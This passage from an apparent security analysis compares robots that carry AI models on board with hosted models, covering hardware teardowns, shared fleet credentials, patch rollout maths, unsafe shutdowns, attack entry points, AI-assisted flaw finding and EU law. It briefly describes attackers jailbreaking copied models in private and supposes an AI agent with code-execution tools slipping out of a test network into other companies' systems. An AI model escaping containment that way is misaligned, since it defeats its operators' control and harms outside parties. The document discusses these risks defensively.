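| Which entry points exist | Radio, sensors, sockets and surroundings, as well as software | Accounts, messages, documents and connected tools | Many physical attacks are hard to carry out |
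| Whether harm can be undone | Not an injury | Often, if there are backups | Nobody can take back leaked data |
| Who can see and log what happens | Partly the owner, partly the maker | The provider | Logs don't help if nobody reads them in time |

### Hardware in the owner's hands

An attacker can buy a robot, take it apart and experiment on it for months without anyone noticing. Mayoral-Vilches (2021) reported in *Small Wonder* that taking industrial robots apart had revealed more than 100 flaws and led to 17 new CVE numbers.

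Secrets stored in a robot are often more valuable to an attacker than the robot itself, because they may work on other people's robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a Hookii robot lawnmower contained login details shared by the whole fleet. Those details, together with weak protection on the maker's server, gave access to 267 connected mowers, and the researchers confirmed that they could have sent commands to any of them.

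Andreas Makris, who had found the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1, discovered a similar problem in Yarbo's garden robots, which can mow lawns or clear snow. Хакер's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026) reports that all the robots had the same root password, and that a software update could restore it if an owner changed it. Makris estimated that more than 11,000 machines were vulnerable.

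Giving each machine its own secret limits the damage only if the server also checks what that secret allows. Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, for example, but Shark's cloud accepted it for commands to other vacuums.

The model file can also be stored on the owner's machine. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot and needs no network connection. A robot like this keeps working when the network fails, but anyone who gains root access may be able to copy the model or replace it with an altered one. How hard that is depends mainly on whether the robot's hardware protects the file. Researchers copied all the software stored on Unitree's Go2 through a cable, so it had little such protection.

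Copying matters less for open models, which anyone can download. But an attacker with a copy can still test thousands of misleading signs or jailbreaks in private, whereas the provider of a hosted model could notice that many failed attempts from one account and block the account.

### How soon a fix reaches every copy

A machine's maker has to write a fix and then get it onto every machine. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Claroty found a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in the software of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work alongside people. Universal Robots released a patch, but TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that it protects customers only once they install it. An attacker needs access to the robot's network to exploit the flaw, and there were no known attacks when it became public.

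Some owners have no patch to install. *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported a flaw in CODESYS, software that runs many makers' industrial controllers. The flaw affected 26 products, and 13 of them had fixes. This problem is common with shared code. In *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities*, dos Santos (2020) warned that a fix to the original code might never reach the firmware of every maker that had reused it.

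A simple model shows how much the speed of installation matters. If a fleet has N machines and a share r of the remaining unpatched machines gets the fix each week, the number still exposed after n weeks is

E = N × (1 − r)ⁿ

The Jeep recall reached about 80 per cent of cars in a year, which corresponds to an r of about 3 per cent. Suppose wireless updates reach 20 per cent of the remaining machines each week, an invented figure. For a fleet of 100,000:

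| Method | Exposed after 4 weeks | Exposed after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at the Jeep's average pace, 3% a week | 88,500 | 69,400 |
| Wireless update, 20% a week | 41,000 | 6,900 |
| Repair on the maker's server, done in a day | 0 | 0 |

Real fleets don't follow this curve exactly. The Jeep recall went faster at first, with 38 per cent of cars fixed by October 2015, and then slowed. Some machines may also never connect. If a tenth of the fleet stays offline, the wireless update leaves about 16,200 machines exposed after 12 weeks instead of 6,900.

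The server's advantage disappears if the company does nothing. SharkNinja took 141 days to repair its cloud service. In the example, a maker that slow would leave all 100,000 machines exposed for 20 weeks. A wireless update sent on the first day would have left only about 1,100 exposed by then.

Some flaws need both a cloud repair and a firmware update. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Olivier Laflamme says that Unitree followed its July cloud repair for the G1 with new firmware on 1 September. The firmware reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though he hasn't tested it. Unlike the cloud repair, which protected every G1 at once, the firmware protects only the robots that have it installed.

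### What switching off does

A provider can shut down a hosted model without physical danger, but stopping a machine can injure people. A robotaxi that stops in traffic can cause a crash, and a window-cleaning robot that holds itself to the glass by suction can fall if the suction stops. Mayoral-Vilches's team found that one such robot, the HOBOT S7 Pro, accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range. They warn that an attacker could turn off the suction while the robot is on a window. The safe response to a fault in this robot is to keep the suction on, so a general rule that robots should stop when in doubt would be dangerous.

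An emergency stop should also stay engaged until it is reset, and only a person standing at the machine should be able to reset it. Makris found that a remote operator could release a Yarbo robot after someone had pressed its emergency stop button. He demonstrated his control by driving another owner's robot towards a journalist from The Verge who was lying on the ground.

Switching off a hosted model can also have physical effects. The robot Moxie lost the ability to talk when its maker could no longer pay for servers, and a robot whose planner runs in the cloud may stop in the middle of a task. A robot with its model on board avoids this problem, but if it never goes online, its maker may be unable to withdraw a dangerous model. This is a drawback of the independence that bus operators want from their suppliers.

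### Entry points and the robot flaw database

Liu and colleagues describe twelve kinds of entry point for attackers. Several apply to hosted models, including the model's supply chain, users' instructions, and stored context or documents. A robot has these too, but attackers can also target its surroundings, its sensors, its estimate of its location, and its movement control.

The extra entry points are often harder to use. Liu and colleagues note that an attack through the scene or the sensors has to work at the right angle and distance, in the available light, and while the machine is moving. Text typed into a hosted model arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. Counting entry points therefore exaggerates how much easier a robot is to attack.

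The Robotic Hacking Community's flaw database, published in December 2026, covers drones and AI software as well as robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws, or 79.1 per cent, over a network or from nearby, and that only eight required touching the hardware. The report doesn't explain the other 229, which may be flaws that an attacker can use only after getting a program or an account onto the machine.

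The claim that most of these flaws need no physical contact is therefore well supported, but it isn't mainly about robots, since only 255 of the records are specific to them. An attacker could exploit 167 of those 255 flaws (65.5 per cent) over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. The group also judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks.

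The low number of flaws that require physical access may partly reflect which flaws people record. Mayoral-Vilches's teardowns found over 100 flaws but produced only 17 new CVE numbers, so databases built on public records could miss many hardware weaknesses. The database's makers also have a commercial interest in the subject. They had help from VicOne, a security company owned by Trend Micro, and CTFtime lists researchers from VicOne's lab as organisers of the group's hacking event.

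The figures also cover only the final attack. Someone who hijacks a stranger's mower over the internet doesn't touch that mower, but may have spent weeks taking apart one of their own. Stopping people from touching a customer's robot doesn't prevent such an attack, because the attacker can learn everything they need from a robot they bought.

### Whether harm can be undone

Feng and colleagues treat recovery as a separate requirement from robustness because a robot's physical actions are typically irreversible. A robust robot keeps working despite a fault, while a recoverable one detects the fault, isolates it and compensates for it. They suggest testing recovery by deliberately introducing faults and measuring how often the robot's fallback succeeds and how long it takes.

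Physical systems also leave less time for checks. A hosted service can hold back a suspicious answer while another program checks it, or ask a person to approve a payment. A robot arm that is already swinging may hit someone before a similar check finishes.

Some harm from hosted systems is permanent too. Mayoral-Vilches's team tested a Hypershell powered exoskeleton, which helps people walk, and found login details that gave access to an estimated 3,300 internal support emails, some containing account recovery codes. The company can change the codes, but it can't restore the privacy of customer messages an intruder has already read.

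The exoskeleton also accepted commands from anyone within Bluetooth range, including commands to its motors. The researchers call this a potential safety risk but did not show that it had injured anyone. A fall could cause lasting harm, which a wrong answer on a screen usually wouldn't. But many physical mistakes, such as putting a mug on the wrong shelf, are easy to correct. How serious a mistake is depends mostly on how much force the machine can use and how close people are to it.

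### Who can see what happened

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can keep a central record that an ordinary user can't erase. A machine's records may be spread among its own storage, the owner's network and the maker's servers. An intruder with root access can delete the records stored on the machine, and legitimate repairs can erase them too. For example, the staff who restored the smaller Polish heat plant erased the logs of the attack on its controllers.

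Makers collect a lot of data from their machines. The Hookii mower sent its position every 30 seconds and operating data every five seconds. The maker's server also showed that at least one outside client had downloaded about 725 megabytes over a 49-day connection. The client could have been a contractor or an intruder, and the people whose gardens the mowers had mapped had no way to know which.

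Owners may not see who is controlling their machine. Spain's INCIBE published an advisory on three flaws in the Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog used by armed forces and security teams. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., one flaw let an attacker join a live session alongside the operator without being noticed, and another let an attacker on the local network lock the operator out. The advisory listed no fix.

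After Makris published his findings, Yarbo promised to add logs of what remote users do. Such a log would be most useful if the owner could read it and the robot also sent a copy elsewhere, so an intruder couldn't erase both. But detailed central records from a home robot with cameras create a privacy risk. A robot that runs its model offline avoids that risk, but nobody at the maker will notice if someone spends a week trying to jailbreak it.

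### Where hosting fails to protect

Many robots rely on cloud-hosted models, so they fall on both sides of the comparison. The Go2 sent spoken orders to a hosted language model, and Moxie and the Eilik toys needed one to talk. An attacker can exploit such a robot's radio, motor controller and stored secrets, and the remote service it depends on can fail, change or accept a malicious order.

Hosting the model in the cloud reduces part of the risk, because the provider can improve its resistance to jailbreaks for every robot at once and has a record of the requests. But the provider can't repair the robot's Bluetooth software, and it may not know whether a plan the model returned led to a collision. An overnight change to the model could also alter how thousands of robots behave before their maker has tested the change. Limits on speed and force should therefore stay on the robot, where neither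 the hosted model nor a lost connection can remove them.

A provider could also lose control of a model on its own servers. For example, the provider might give an agent tools for running programs and test it on a network meant to be isolated. If the isolation has a gap, the agent could reach other companies' systems, even though the provider still holds the hardware and the model file.

Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee containment, but it would make the response easier, because the provider could stop every copy of the agent from one place once it noticed the problem. The maker of 100 hijacked robots in 100 buildings might have to send people to many of the buildings.

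### AI finds flaws faster than owners install fixes

Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that the security company Forescout used an AI tool to examine ten popular sets of networking software that many makers build into small devices. The tool helped the researchers find 99 flaws in 90 hours, work they estimated would have taken nine months without it. Nine months is roughly 1,500 working hours for one person, so the tool made the work perhaps 17 times faster.

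The speed-up on robots seems to be smaller. Mayoral-Vilches's team used an AI tool called CAI to find 38 flaws in the mower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner, which they say would previously have taken months of specialised work. But a human-led outside team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, and in the paper's own comparison, CAI was three to five times faster than experts. The researchers also make CAI, a person supervised it throughout, and the times were not measured under controlled conditions. The results are good evidence that AI makes such work quicker and easier, but not that it cuts months to hours.

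Repairs are not keeping up with the discovery of software flaws. invidis' *Found, but not fixed* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told software projects about more than 5,000 flaws, but only about 600 had been fixed by early November. Anthropic blamed a shortage of human review. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security measured just eight days between a flaw's publication and its exploitation. In the example fleet, even the wireless update would leave about 77,500 of the 100,000 machines exposed on the eighth day.

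Large numbers of reported flaws can be misleading. The German router maker Fritz! ran AI models over its own operating system and got about 5,000 findings, but hasn't published how many are real. In a comparison that invidis describes, three AI models agreed on only one of 121 results, and human reviewers reduced the share rated high or critical from 45 to 26 per cent. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky counted 2.9 times as many flaws in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Kaspersky also warned that some published attack methods were incorrect and possibly written by AI, and that checking them delays real repairs.

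Finding a flaw also doesn't show what effect it would have in a working plant. Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* (2026) describes 22 new flaws in serial converters, the kind of device that attackers disabled in Ukraine and Poland. The company argues that to judge the danger, people still need to know how the equipment behaves and fails where it is installed. Forescout sells products for this purpose, but the Polish farms support its point because they kept generating power after their converters stopped working.

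Makers can use the same tools to find flaws before they sell a product, so AI could eventually make new machines safer. But it probably helps attackers more when machines are already in use. A provider that finds a flaw in its own server can repair it the same day, while a robot maker has to wait for owners to install the fix. Until a patch arrives, an owner can reduce the risk by taking the machine off the internet or restricting what can connect to it, as Kaspersky recommends for software in general.

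### What EU law requires of makers

Two EU laws require the maker to do some of this work. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most products that connect to a network or another device, including robot vacuums, walking robots and industrial controllers. It also covers the maker's servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions, so a missing authorisation check like DJI's would count as a flaw in the product.

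Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duties also cover products sold before the Act applied. They don't cover a flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated, so SharkNinja would not have had to report the flaw in its vacuums if nobody had misused it.

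Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027 and generally apply to products sold from then on. Makers will have to assess the risks, ship products with secure default settings and fix flaws without delay. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. Products must be able to record relevant internal activity, which should make intrusions easier to investigate. A maker that breaks the main rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

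The Act can't make an owner install an update, but it requires automatic security updates by default where they are suitable. That should raise r for household robots in the patching example. Factories may prefer to delay updates until a planned stop, because an update that restarts a robot arm in the middle of a job can be dangerous too.

The Machinery Regulation (2023) deals more directly with physical harm. According to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, it applies from 20 January 2027 and requires that a machine's control system not create a dangerous situation even when a malicious third party interferes. Makers must also protect safety-critical software against tampering and ensure that the machine keeps evidence of interventions in that software. An emergency stop that a stranger could undo over the internet, like Yarbo's, would be very hard to reconcile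 with these rules.

Neither law covers ordinary cars and buses. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles that come under the EU's type-approval rules for vehicle safety, and the Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles but not machinery mounted on them. Carmakers instead have to follow UN Regulations 155 and 156, which set no 24-hour deadline for reporting an attack. The Machinery Regulation also excludes most electrical household appliances, so a robot vacuum will usually fall under the Cyber Resilience Act alone.

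A hosted model sold only as an online service generally falls outside both laws. If a robot maker builds another company's hosted model into its product, the maker still has to take care that the model doesn't compromise the robot's security, even though it can't inspect or repair the model.
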